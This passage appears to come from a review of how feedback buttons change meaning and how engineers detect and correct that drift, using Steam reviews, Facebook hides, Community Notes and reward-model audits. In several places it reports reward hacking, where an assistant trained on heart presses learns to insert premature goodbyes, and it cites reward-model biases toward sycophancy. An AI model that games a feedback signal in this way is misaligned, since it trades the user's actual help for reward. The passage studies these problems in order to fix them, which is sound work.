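Most people in these studies were paid or had volunteered to teach, knew what the learner was supposed to do and watched it closely. Few app users are in that position. In Ho and colleagues' experiments, people had to choose a response to every move, even if it was to do nothing. Cobot's users responded to about 5 per cent of its actions. Users of Meta's assistant put a heart on about 0.1 per cent of its answers. Many of those users were probably thinking about the conversation rather than training.

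The experiments therefore apply most directly to users who are trying to train something, such as viewers on real services who press "not interested" to get a more varied feed. We can reasonably expect that a press from these users can be a request about the future, that it depends on what they believe about the algorithm, and that they will press less once they have what they want. A heart pressed as a goodbye needs a different explanation, because the user is communicating with the assistant as a conversational partner and isn't trying to teach it any behaviour.

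App users also see much less of what their feedback does. A virtual dog changes its route within a few moves, but a chat assistant may change only with the next release, and then in response to everyone's combined presses. Ho and colleagues' teachers failed to correct a bad loop even when they could watch it happen, so it would be optimistic to expect app users to notice that their presses were teaching an assistant the wrong lesson and to change how they pressed.

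A few people can account for most button presses, so deliberate teachers may make up a larger share of the logged feedback than of the users. User M on LambdaMOO was a deliberate teacher who gave feedback often, though users there were unusually curious about software. Other heavy users, such as Facebook's superhiders, may not know they are teaching a system.

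## Detecting that a button's meaning has changed

Cobot's rewards fell while it was learning what its users wanted, so a falling press rate can be a sign of success. It can also mean that the product has got worse, or that people now use the button for something else. Press counts fit all three explanations equally well, so engineers need other information to tell them apart. Facebook and Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, have used three kinds of test on live services. Three other kinds come mostly from research or are still proposals.

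### Why the press rate isn't enough

Steam players review a game by recommending it or not, and can add a comment. On 30 October 2019, Valve began asking players inside the Steam app to review games they had recently played. Reviews rose from about 17,000 a day to about 70,000. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Ask More, Hear Less*, analysed 21.6 million reviews of 315 popular games. The share of positive reviews rose from 81.0 per cent in the nearly three years before the change to 91.4 per cent in the 14 months after it.

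The prompt had raised scores by changing who answered, but someone who saw only those percentages might have concluded that the games had improved. Chen and colleagues compared reviews written just before and just after three hours of play, when they infer the prompt first appeared. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just after three hours as just before, and the jump in the positive share at that point grew by 6.6 percentage points.

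The new mix of reviewers also responded less to bad news. Chen and colleagues looked for months in which reviews from players' first two hours had become more negative. Among reviews written just past three hours, a rating label with fixed cut-offs picked up 42 per cent of these downturns before the change but only 12 per cent afterwards, so an engineer who kept the old alarm settings would have received far fewer alarms. Among reviews written just before three hours, the label continued to pick up more than 40 per cent.

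Evidence from outside the reviews, however, shows that the overall score could still reflect serious problems after the change. The researchers found 143 episodes in which developers admitted to a failure, such as a broken update. The score fell by 1.0 point during such episodes before the change and by 2.9 points after it. The early reviews barely changed in response to these failures, so they are a doubtful standard for judging the other reviews.

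### Contradictory signals from one user

Some pairs of actions, such as liking a post and then hiding it, make little sense together if both buttons have their intended meaning. Engineers can compare how often a user hides posts they liked with how often they hide other posts. Just counting the liked posts each user hides is less informative, because someone who hides half the posts they see will hide some liked ones by chance.

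Suppose someone sees 200 posts, likes 20 and hides 100. If they hide posts because they dislike them, they should hide hardly any of the posts they liked. If they hide 15 of those 20, they have hidden 75 per cent of the posts they liked, compared with 47 per cent of the others, and are probably using "hide" for another purpose.

This test would have detected Facebook's superhiders, and judging from Tas and Wang's account, Facebook's engineers used something like it. Tas and Wang don't say whether Facebook kept checking for such pairs on other buttons.

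A contradiction shows that at least one signal is misleading, but not which one. A user may like a cousin's baby photo out of politeness, then hide it because they are tired of baby photos. In that case the like is misleading, while "hide" has its intended meaning.

People also change their minds as they learn more about an item. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites a study of news readers in which more than half of clicks did not reflect the reader's actual preference. A headline can attract someone to an article they then dislike, so a click followed by a thumbs-down is not in itself a sign that a button's meaning has changed. A sudden rise in the rate of such contradictions is stronger evidence, although a redesign that causes more accidental likes would produce the same rise.

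### Monthly audits

Repeated audits can detect drift. Each month, engineers randomly sample thumbs-down presses from the log, and experts judge whether the answers were correct without knowing which month the answers came from. The engineers track the share of thumbs-down presses that fell on correct answers. If users start pressing thumbs-down to protest a price rise, that share should go up.

The number of presses to audit depends on how small a rise the company wants to detect. To compare a share *p*₁ in one period with a share *p*₂ in another, the experts need to judge about

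*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

presses in each period. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent of comparisons in which nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. For a rise from 10 to 15 per cent, *n* is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or 682. A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so about 690 audited presses per period are enough. Detecting a rise from 10 to 12 per cent takes about 3,840.

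At 690 presses a month, the experts would judge 8,280 a year, fewer than the 8,975 items that Etienne and Çelebi labelled by themselves. Repeating their audit of false-news reports a year later could have shown whether the share of items without a disputable claim was growing. One-off audits of live services exist, but monthly audits with an alarm still appear to be only a proposal.

Frequent testing creates false alarms. If nothing changed all year, twelve independent monthly comparisons at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one alarm in 46 per cent of years. A company could set a stricter threshold or wait for a second alarm before acting. The formula treats every press as independent, so it is too optimistic if a few users made most of the presses in the sample.

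An improvement in the assistant can also set off the alarm. Suppose users press thumbs-down on 3.6 per cent of wrong answers and 0.1 per cent of correct ones. When a fifth of all answers are wrong, 10 per cent of the thumbs-down fall on correct answers. If a new model makes half as many errors and users behave exactly as before, that share doubles to 20 per cent, because there are fewer wrong answers to complain about. To avoid a false alarm, the experts should also judge a random sample of answers that nobody rated. The engineers can then estimate how often people press thumbs-down on a correct answer, which in this example stays at 0.1 per cent.

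The experts' form also needs careful design, since an answer can be correct and still deserve a thumbs-down. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues had people check how a language model had sorted users' complaints, their guidelines separated objective faults, such as broken code, from personal preferences, such as "Make it shorter". An audit that recorded only whether the answer was correct could not distinguish a request for brevity from a protest about prices. Experts may also become stricter or more lenient over the months, which mixing some old items into each new batch would reveal.

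### Comparing groups on equal answers

Exam designers have a method for finding questions that work differently for different groups. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability, but from different groups, have different chances of answering it correctly. The comparison has to match people on ability, because a difference in raw results may only reflect what each group has learned.

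For a feedback button, the press replaces the correct answer and the quality of the item replaces ability. Engineers sort answers into bands of similar quality, using expert judgements, and compare the groups within each band. Here is an example with invented numbers of thumbs-down:

| Quality of the answer | English speakers | Croatian speakers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 of 80,000 (0.5%) | 40 of 4,000 (1.0%) | 2.0 |
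| Poor | 600 of 20,000 (3.0%) | 180 of 6,000 (3.0%) | 1.0 |
| All answers | 1,000 of 100,000 (1.0%) | 220 of 10,000 (2.2%) | 2.2 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a Croatian speaker presses thumbs-down, divided by the odds for an English speaker. Overall, Croatian speakers press it more than twice as often, mostly because they get more poor answers. If they had pressed at the English speakers' rate in each quality band, their overall rate would still have been 2.0 per cent. The remaining difference comes entirely from presses on good answers, so those are the ones to investigate.

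A standard way to combine the bands is the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio,

Σ(*ad*/*n*) / Σ(*bc*/*n*),

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of Croatian answers in a band with and without a thumbs-down, *c* and *d* are the same for English answers, and *n* is the band's total. The result here is 172.2 / 153.2, or 1.12. An engineer who looked only at this figure might decide that there was little to worry about, so the separate bands are worth reading first.

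This method could have helped explain why French Instagram users reported so many scams as false news, by comparing how often French and American users chose that category for equally blatant scams.

The two groups can also be this year's users and last year's. A company could keep an old version of its assistant running for a small random share of users. If the old version also gets fewer hearts over time, the new model isn't the cause. People may have changed how they use the heart, or they may now expect more from an assistant.

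The main source of false alarms is poor matching. If engineers gave a badly translated game the same quality rating for everyone, honest complaints from one group would look like misuse of the button. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* lists translation problems and poor network connections as possible reasons why experiences differ. Steam now shows some customers a review score based only on reviews in their own language. PC Gamer's *steam launches language specific review scores* quotes Valve as saying that such scores better capture how different groups of customers feel.

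Groups also have different tastes. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) estimated how much individual annotators differed in what they liked about chatbot answers. Most preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but about 18 per cent preferred paragraphs. These annotators are rating honestly, but a comparison of groups would still flag them. For feedback buttons, the method as a whole is still a proposal. Valve's scores by language allow for differences between groups but don't test what causes them.

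### Asking people why they pressed

A company can also show a short question after a random sample of presses. Facebook did this on its live service, where people who hid a post would sometimes see a list of possible reasons they didn't like it, according to Inverse's *Facebook News Feed Will Try to Show You Stuff You Actually Like*.

That question assumed that the user didn't like the post. Someone who was archiving it could answer truthfully only if the list included an option like "I've finished with it". With that option, the survey could have identified the superhiders' motive directly, even for people who never pressed "like".

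Answers to a follow-up question can also change a user's feed. A Facebook user interviewed for *How does the User's Knowledge of the Recommender Influence their Behavior?* (2021) described dismissing an item, choosing "irrelevant" as the reason, and reading that no more recommendations like it would appear. Users who have learned this may choose "irrelevant" to get that result, whatever their real reason for dismissing an item, and so repurpose the follow-up question too. A research survey should tell people that their reply won't affect their feed.

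The hardest problem with asking users why they pressed a button is that their reason can affect whether they reply. People who give an assistant a heart to say goodbye have usually left by the time the question appears. Suppose 1,000 people give hearts, 400 to say goodbye and 600 because they liked the answer. If 5 per cent of those saying goodbye and 30 per cent of those who liked the answer reply, the company gets 20 replies about goodbyes and 180 about good answers. It would conclude that 10 per cent of hearts are goodbyes, when 40 per cent are.

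With 200 replies, the company can be certain only that the share is between 2 per cent, if none of the silent users were saying goodbye, and 82 per cent, if all of them were. It can narrow that range by checking the log to see whether the silent users' conversations were more likely to have ended than those of users who replied. A change in who replies can also look like semantic drift. If a redesign makes the question appear sooner, more departing users will see it, and the measured share of farewells will rise even though nobody is using the heart differently.

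Steam's prompt had a similar gap, because people who quit before playing for about three hours never saw it. Chen and colleagues estimate that when opinion changed, the extra reviews shifted only about half as much as voluntary ones.

People may also not know why they prefer something. Movva and colleagues compared 5,000 written explanations from annotators with features their software found in the same pairs of answers. About 60 per cent of the explanations matched at least one of the four features that distinguished the two answers, while 33 per cent matched at least one of four features chosen at random from the rest. The stated reasons are therefore informative, but a language model judged the matches, and many explanations were too brief or vague to match anything.

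### Inspecting the reward model

If a button's meaning changes, a reward model trained on its presses should change too. Engineers can train a new reward model on each month's presses and check which features raise an answer's score when its quality stays the same. With Meta's heart button, they could have taken answers from the middle of conversations, added a goodbye to each and scored them again. A clear rise in the scores would have revealed the "bye" pattern before anyone trained an assistant to get more hearts.

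Usually, though, nobody knows in advance which feature to test. Movva and colleagues developed a method that finds candidates in pairs of answers. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its content, then subtracts one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe each difference using about four features out of 32. A language model reads examples of each feature and names it, for instance "uses emojis". A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after adjusting for length.

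The researchers applied this method to seven datasets. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer correctly refused a toxic request and the other often complied. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 most extreme pairs and trained a reward model on the altered data. It chose the right answer to safety questions 46.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for a model trained on the original labels and 25 per cent for guessing.

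A feature can predict which answer wins without being what people were reacting to. In another dataset, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win, although 75 per cent of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that sustainability had little to do with what the prompts asked. An engineer who saw only the 34-point gap might have suspected a political protest.

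In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) check explanations by rewriting the answers. They add the suspected behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and remove it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible. An explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. Even after they trained a model to suggest explanations that would pass, only 38 to 48 per cent did. Clumsy rewriting may have caused some of the failures, but plausibility is not enough to show that an explanation is correct.

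*DynaCF* (2026) turns the same idea into a measure of how much a reward model depends on surface features. If *R* is the score, the preferred answer *y*⁺ beats the other answer *y*⁻ by the margin

*m* = *R*(*y*⁺) − *R*(*y*⁻).

Software rewrites *y*⁺ to neutralise features such as formatting or tone, then records how much *m* changes and whether the preference reverses. If no valid rewrite exists, the method sets the sensitivity to zero. This makes an untested pair look the same as one that passed, so engineers should count the two separately.

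A confirmed bias in a reward model may have nothing to do with a button. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, sycophancy and overconfidence. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose and refine possible biases, and found that a leading open model favoured redundant spacing. *UNMASK* (2026), which searches data for misleading shortcuts, detected length and formatting effects in a benchmark of human preferences, although no one had specified them in advance.

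Some differences between reward models predate the feedback. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading open reward models and traced differences in their values to the language models they were built from. Engineers looking for drift should therefore train each month's reward model from the same language model and check whether the features it rewards have changed. A bias that was just as strong last month can't be the result of a change in the button's meaning since then.

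Han and colleagues examined the heart model behind a live test, but most of this newer work uses public models and datasets. It is also unclear how well inspecting a reward model can predict what a policy will exploit. *reward-lens* (2026), a set of tools for examining reward models, proposes an experiment to test this. Researchers would leave one aspect of quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the tools to predict which aspect would suffer, then train a policy and check the prediction.

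### Catching campaigns by their bursts

In a coordinated campaign, many people press the same button on the same target at once, often producing a burst that ordinary repurposing doesn't. Valve has looked for such bursts on Steam since March 2019. Its statement, reprinted in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*, defines a review bomb as many reviews posted in a short time to lower a game's score. Valve calls a bomb off-topic if it considers the subject unrelated to whether future buyers will be happy with the game.

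Valve's software checks all games for unusual review activity, and employees investigate the cause by reading reviews and discussions. If they decide that a review bomb is off-topic, they exclude all reviews from that period from the game's score and notify the developer. The reviews stay on the site, and customers can choose to see scores that include them.

Valve's statement doesn't include the detection formula, but a simple version would compare each day's count with the recent average. Suppose a game normally gets 25 negative reviews a day. If players reviewed it independently, the standard deviation would be about 5, the square root of 25, so a day with 60 would be seven standard deviations above normal. Real counts vary more because sales and updates bring players in waves. The average also has to be recent, since a detector tuned to 17,000 daily reviews across Steam would have been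 useless once there were 70,000.

When Valve ran its software on Steam's entire history, only a small share of the unusual periods were off-topic review bombs. A broken update, for example, can cause a surge of honest complaints. Valve had introduced charts of review activity in 2017, and Rock Paper Shotgun's *Steam now fighting review bombs with diagrams* describes one flagged surge that seemed to combine complaints about less frequent updates and bans, which could well matter to a future buyer.

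Bursts can also be positive. RPG Codex's *Positive "Review Bombs"*, a copy of a later post by Valve, discusses *Assassin's Creed Unity*, which its publisher gave away after the fire at Notre-Dame. Some players may have used reviews to thank the publisher, but a giveaway also attracts new players, who may just like the game.

Even after reading the reviews, Valve's staff have to decide what the score is for. After what it called long debates, Valve classed complaints about copy protection as off-topic because it believed the typical player didn't care much about them. Yet Steamworks Documentation's *User Reviews*, Valve's guide for developers, describes reviews about business practices as valid feedback. A player who won't buy games with copy protection has given useful advice to others who avoid them, and may have used the button for its stated purpose.

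Removing a whole period also discards honest reviews, as Valve acknowledges. Software that analyzes the text could be more selective. *A NLP Approach to "Review Bombing" in Metacritic PC Videogames User Ratings* (2024) separates review bombing from ordinary negative reviews by their wording. Some cases are easy, such as a reviewer who says they came to help lower the score. But the paper's examples of bombing also include a call to boycott a developer that cites one of the developer's games as proof of poor quality, which could be an angry but honest review.

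A single burst can also contain opposing campaigns. *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings* (Cantone, Tomaselli and Mazzeo, 2021) studied the reaction to *The Last of Us Part II* on the review site Metacritic. Ideologically motivated low ratings prompted other users to post high ones to offset them. Removing only the low ratings would have left an artificially high score.

There is little public evidence of how accurate Valve's system is. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year* gives the total for 2019, which doesn't show how many bombs Valve missed or how many reasonable protests it removed. Valve says in its documentation that it has seen no correlation between review bombs and purchases, but gives no data. Chen and colleagues found apparent traces of the filter in their dataset, where 15 days of reviews were missing across three large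 games. *Rocket League* had no reviews for 1 to 9 May 2019, just after its studio's sale to Epic Games, a rival of Valve.

Burst detection might have caught the rapid copyright complaints in Albania. It is less suited to campaigns that spread their reports over weeks, because the number of reports might never be unusually high on any one day.

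## Correcting for mixed meanings

A slow campaign may never cause a burst of reports, but the accounts behind it build up a record. If fact-checkers have rejected most of an account's past reports, its next report should count for less. Engineers can also require agreement between people who usually disagree, use a trusted signal to interpret presses, redesign the buttons, or limit what a press can do.

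### Weighting people by their record

The standard model for weighting people comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, considered patient records that contain errors and have no known true answer to check them against. Their model gives each observer a separate error rate for each possible true answer. For a "false news" button, this means two numbers per user: how often they report false items and how often they report true ones. The two numbers determine how much a report should change the odds that an item is false:

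odds after = odds before × P(report | false) / P(report | true).

If 7 per cent of the items in a queue are false (the share that fact-checkers had confirmed in Etienne and Çelebi's audit), the odds that a given item is false are 7 to 93. If a careful user reports 80 per cent of false items and 10 per cent of true ones, a report from that user multiplies those odds by eight, to 56 to 93, or about a 38 per cent chance that the item is false.

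| User | Reports false items | Reports true items | Chance the item is false after a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | 38% |
| Indiscriminate | 50% | 50% | 7% |
| Contrary | 10% | 80% | 0.9% |

The indiscriminate user's report does not change the chance that the item is false. The contrary user's report is useful evidence that the item is true, and a system that ignored people with bad records would lose it. If a second careful user independently reports the same item, the chance that it is false rises to 83 per cent.

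When nobody knows which items are false, the method starts with a guess, such as the majority's verdict on each item. It estimates every user's error rates against that guess, uses the rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates barely change. The result can overrule a majority. *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) gives an example in which two annotators choose label 1 and a more accurate one chooses label 2, which is four times as common as label 1. The model gives label 1 a probability of 11 per cent.

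Without outside evidence, though, the method's estimate of the truth is whatever best explains how people agree. If most users report articles they dislike, it may end up detecting disliked articles and rating the people who check facts as unreliable. Passonneau and Carpenter note that the model cannot separate "the truth from the lies" if too many annotators are adversarial.

Expert verdicts can solve this problem. In *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals* (2017), Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues simulated false-news reports on a real network of 4,039 Facebook users. In each of 100 rounds, 25 new stories appeared and an expert checked five. Their algorithm learned each user's accuracy from the expert's verdicts and worked well even when most users were spammers who were wrong 90 per cent of the time.

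The algorithm also had to use some of the expert's time to learn about users. Suppose one user is known to be slightly better than chance, and another is either always right or always wrong, but the algorithm doesn't know which. If it always acts on its best guess, it may keep following the first user and never find out about the second. Tschiatschek and colleagues avoided this by having the algorithm draw each user's accuracy at random from the range that the evidence allowed, so that it sometimes tested users it knew little about. Unlike real users, however, their simulated users never changed their habits.

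The Dawid and Skene model makes the same assumption. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the model requires each person's behaviour to stay constant, people to make errors independently, and responses to depend on an item only through its true label. Semantic drift violates the first condition, coordinated reporting violates the second, and farewell hearts violate the third. If five accounts with records of careful reporting coordinate to report a true article, the formula gives a probability above 99.9 per cent that the article is false. The organisers could build those records by reporting obvious hoaxes first.

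### When the unusual users have a point

Someone whose presses rarely match other people's may be careless or see something that others miss. In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) examined a random sample of 100 social media posts from one dataset in which annotators had disagreed about whether each post was sexist. They judged 69 per cent of the disagreements to be valid differences of opinion rather than mistakes. For example, annotators disagreed about whether a compliment comparing women to delicate flowers was sexist.

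Choosing which annotators to believe also changed the models' predictions more than it changed the labels themselves. In the test data, 31.5 per cent of posts were sexist according to the majority labels and 34.3 per cent according to the minority (least popular) labels. One language model classified 31.5 per cent of posts as sexist when trained on majority labels and 43.4 per cent when trained on minority labels. Another went from 28.3 to 48.6 per cent. Minority labels therefore aren't a safe default either, because models trained on them may classify too many posts as sexist.

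Reliability weights can make the problem worse than a simple vote would, because a vote still counts dissenters each time. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) warns that if engineers weight annotators to predict the majority better, those who often disagree with it may lose their influence altogether. Agreement statistics encourage this because, as *The Consensus Trap* (2026) points out, a team can raise its score by removing the people who disagree.

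As an alternative, *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving less weight to annotators who contradict themselves and to items whose ratings depend on how the question is framed. This would avoid discounting people with unusual but steady views. But it would also miss Facebook's superhiders, whose hides the company had to discount, because someone who hides every post to archive it is perfectly consistent.

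Expert verdicts help only if the experts judge the same thing the button is meant to measure. A fact-checker can settle whether an article is false, but no one has similar authority over whether a post is offensive. Zhang and colleagues found that users and platforms often disagree about what content should be removed, and warned that an accuracy score that ignores users' views could drive away users who are committed to reporting.

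### Requiring agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, uses disagreement between raters instead of trying to remove it. Its software looks for volunteers' notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model. The predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* is

*r̂ᵤₙ* = *μ* + *iᵤ* + *iₙ* + *fᵤfₙ*.

Here *μ* is a constant for the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *iᵤ* is the user's leniency, and *iₙ* is the note's own helpfulness. The last term multiplies the user's viewpoint by the note's, so the predicted rating is higher when both have the same sign. The software infers these viewpoints from which users rate which notes highly, without any data on users' politics.

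The software chooses the values that minimise

Σ(*r* − *r̂*)² + 0.15(*μ*² + *iᵤ*² + *iₙ*²) + 0.03(*fᵤ*² + *fₙ*²),

where *r* is the actual rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful. Large values incur a penalty, and the penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint. The model therefore explains praise by shared viewpoint where it can.

Suppose *μ* is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient with *iᵤ* at zero, and their viewpoints are +1 or −1. If many raters on both sides give a note 1, its helpfulness has to supply the remaining 0.8, because a nonzero viewpoint for the note would raise the prediction for one side and lower it for the other. If only the +1 side has rated the note, also with 1s, helpfulness and viewpoint together must supply 0.8, and the split with the lowest penalty is 0.13 for helpfulness and 0.67 for viewpoint. A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40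 to appear publicly, so the note rated by both sides passes easily and the note rated by one side fails, although both received only 1s.

In Twitter's own survey of 15,935 users, people who saw a note selected by the algorithm were about 26 per cent less likely to agree with the misleading tweet. In an earlier survey, the reduction was 41 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for notes chosen by a large majority of raters. But Wojcik and colleagues had used that survey to pick the algorithm, so 26 per cent is probably the better estimate. The algorithm's notes also seemed more helpful than those chosen by the simpler methods, by about three percentage points among Democrats and ten among Republicans. In Twitter's live trial, people who saw notes were 25 to 34 per cent less likely to like or retweet the posts.

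The main drawback is that most notes never appear. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that X publishes about 9 per cent of notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted the algorithm in 2025, publishes 6 per cent and has concluded that the system is too slow and too easy to manipulate to extend to more countries.

Part of the delay comes from the penalty on helpfulness, which has the same effect as starting every note with about nine ratings of zero. If a note's ratings average 0.6 after the other terms have been subtracted, its score after *k* ratings is 0.6 × *k* / (*k* + 9). The score is 0.32 after ten ratings and reaches 0.40 after 18. In a reconstruction of the algorithm, Laprevotte found that 34 per cent of the notes that failed only on this score had good enough ratings but too few of them. Waiting often doesn't help, since 44 per cent of the older notes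 in this group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

Even a favourable rating can lower a note's score. If a rating is worth 0.3 after subtracting the effects of the rater's leniency and viewpoint, it is more favourable than those would predict, but it still lowers the score of a note just above 0.40. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters graded these about as highly as the notes that only X published. X hasn't tried the rule on its live service.

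Manipulation is a more serious objection. In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran the published code on simulated raters whose honesty they controlled. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm missed only 1.3 per cent of helpful notes. With realistically sparse ratings, it missed at least 30 to 40 per cent, even though all the raters were honest.

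The researchers then added saboteurs, raters who marked down any note that deserved to appear. When saboteurs made up about 12 per cent of all raters, no helpful note was published. Community Notes filters out raters who match the final verdict less than two thirds of the time, but by then the saboteurs had shifted the verdicts, so they passed. When saboteurs targeted only one side's notes, about 20 per cent could suppress all of that side's helpful notes, and as few as 5 per cent could suppress nine in ten if honest raters were polarised and rated selectively. Real saboteurs would have to recruit a large share of the volunteers, but Truong and colleagues used the same assumptions about raters that are built into the algorithm, so the test was not unfair.

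This remedy also removes only meanings that divide people along the viewpoint the model has learned. It can discount a partisan's rating of an opponent's note, but not hearts clicked to say goodbye, because people of every political persuasion say goodbye. If both sides marked a note as helpful because it was funny, the model would count the humor as helpfulness.

The viewpoint model and the basic Dawid and Skene method both learn from several people's ratings of the same item, but usually only one person sees each answer from a chat assistant. To use either method, a company would have to show the same answers to many people or treat similar answers as one item.

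### Interpreting other signals through an anchor

An anchor avoids the need for several raters, since it compares different actions by the same person. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, applied this method to Twitter's notifications about tweets, with the "See less often" control as the anchor. They assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value, then used the control to infer what clicks, replies and other actions indicate about value.

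This simplified example uses invented numbers. Suppose people press "See less often" on 2 per cent of the notifications they don't value and never on those they do. If they press it on 0.7 per cent of the notifications they click, then 0.7 / 2, or 35 per cent, of clicked notifications had no value to them, so 65 per cent of clicks indicate value. If they press it on 0.1 per cent of the notifications they reply to, the same calculation shows that 95 per cent of replies indicate value.

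The full model allows for the order in which people act, and this turned out to be essential. People often open a notification before deciding that they want fewer like it. A version of the model that ignored this link treated a click as a bad sign:

| Action | Estimated chance of value, link ignored | Estimated chance of value, full model |
|---|---|---|
| Click | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
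| Following a link | 32% | 84% |
| Reply | 57% | 93% |

Both versions started from a 50 per cent chance of value. The full model's order looks sensible, and nobody had to set the weights by hand, as Facebook did for its reactions. But Milli and colleagues judged the model mainly by whether its estimates fitted their expectations, and reported no trial of whether users were better off with a feed built on it. The estimates also depend on a rough assumption that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those the algorithm chose had some.

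The correction depends on the anchor having one meaning. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favourite" as an anchor because people also used it to bookmark tweets and end conversations. "See less often" is safer but can still be ambiguous. Because it refers to frequency, someone could press it on a tweet they were glad to see because they get too many notifications, much as Li and colleagues' interviewees pressed "not interested" to get more variety.

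Suppose people also press the control on 0.5 per cent of the notifications they value. In the simplified example, the estimated value of a click falls from 65 to 49 per cent and that of a reply from 95 to 71 per cent. Replies still rank above clicks because the extra presses are equally common on everything people value. Now suppose people press the control mostly after replying, to dismiss notifications they have dealt with. If they do this for 1.5 per cent of the valued notifications they reply to, the estimated value of a reply drops to 24 per cent, below that of a click, and a ranking system would avoid the tweets people most wanted to answer.

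A repurposed anchor is worse than an ordinary repurposed button because it distorts how the model interprets every other signal. Nothing in the model can reveal the mistake, since the anchor is used to define value. A company could reduce the risk by asking a random sample of people why they pressed the button, then replacing the assumed zero with a measured rate, separately for replies, clicks and other actions.

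### Giving each meaning its own button

The other remedies are attempts to separate meanings after people have pressed the same button. A redesign can separate them beforehand, as the guidance channel in Sophie's Kitchen did, and it can help even if some people keep using the old button. In the earlier table of hearts, a poor farewell tied with a good ordinary answer at 0.12 per cent of views. If half of the people who use the heart to say goodbye switched to a "wave" button, the poor farewell would fall to 0.09 per cent and the good answer would score higher. Adding a goodbye to a good answer would still earn it extra hearts, but fewer than before.

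Clearer presses can be worth having even if offering more choices means fewer responses. If the new design halved the use of every button equally, the order of the answers would stay the same, and the company would need about twice as many views to collect the same number of presses. Collecting more presses would not, however, separate the meanings mixed together in a single button.

Losing responses matters more if some kinds of users drop out more than others. Steam's prompt roughly quadrupled the number of reviews and also changed who wrote them. A new button could reduce the number of responses and also change who gives them, if hurried users stopped responding and enthusiasts carried on.

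Birdwatch reduced the burden by letting raters mark a note as helpful or not without choosing from the follow-up list of reasons. Twitter later added a "somewhat helpful" option, which made up about 7 per cent of ratings in the first 45 weeks, although it was unavailable at the start. Truong and colleagues found that it made up 3 per cent in data from June 2025. Most raters evidently choose one of the extremes even when a middle option is available. These figures don't show whether the added option changed how many people gave ratings.

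New buttons can acquire new meanings, as Facebook's "haha" apparently did when people used it to mock posts. Engineers also have to treat the separate buttons differently, which Facebook at first did not do. A redesign makes old data harder to use, because hearts sent before the wave button was added include goodbyes that later hearts mostly don't.

### Limiting what a press can do

A company that can't tell the meanings apart can still limit the damage, as Meta did by giving the predicted heart a small weight. Han and colleagues proposed a stricter rule, in which the heart counts only if the answer scores well on helpfulness. They expected this rule to allow a goodbye when the user is really leaving and to discourage one in the middle of a conversation.

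In an invented example, a full answer scores 1.5 for helpfulness and 0.5 for hearts, while a premature farewell scores 1.0 and 2.0. With weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for hearts, the farewell wins by 1.30 to 1.20. Two approaches reverse this result. The first cuts the weight for hearts to 0.1, so the full answer wins by 1.10 to 0.90. The second keeps that weight at 0.3 but counts hearts only when helpfulness is at least 1.3, so the full answer wins by 1.20 to 0.70.

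Neither method prevents smaller losses of helpfulness. If the farewell scored 1.4 for helpfulness, it would pass the threshold and win under both rules. This may be why even Meta's moderate version produced "bye" more often than the baseline. The reward model that produces the helpfulness score also has its own biases, so a strict threshold could block answers that users rightly prefer.

The most cautious option is to use presses only for monitoring, so that the model isn't trained toward answers that attract farewell hearts. But if engineers reject every version that gets fewer hearts and keep trying until one passes, they are still selecting for hearts, only more slowly. Monitoring is safer when a fall in hearts prompts someone to read conversations and find the cause than when it automatically blocks the release.

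Paid experts' judgements have a similar weakness to button feedback, although relying on experts alone would be simpler. Han and colleagues argue that annotators who follow written guidelines express the priorities of the researchers who wrote them, while users have many different goals. An expert can judge whether a reply to a lonely person is accurate and polite, but can't easily tell whether it comforted them.

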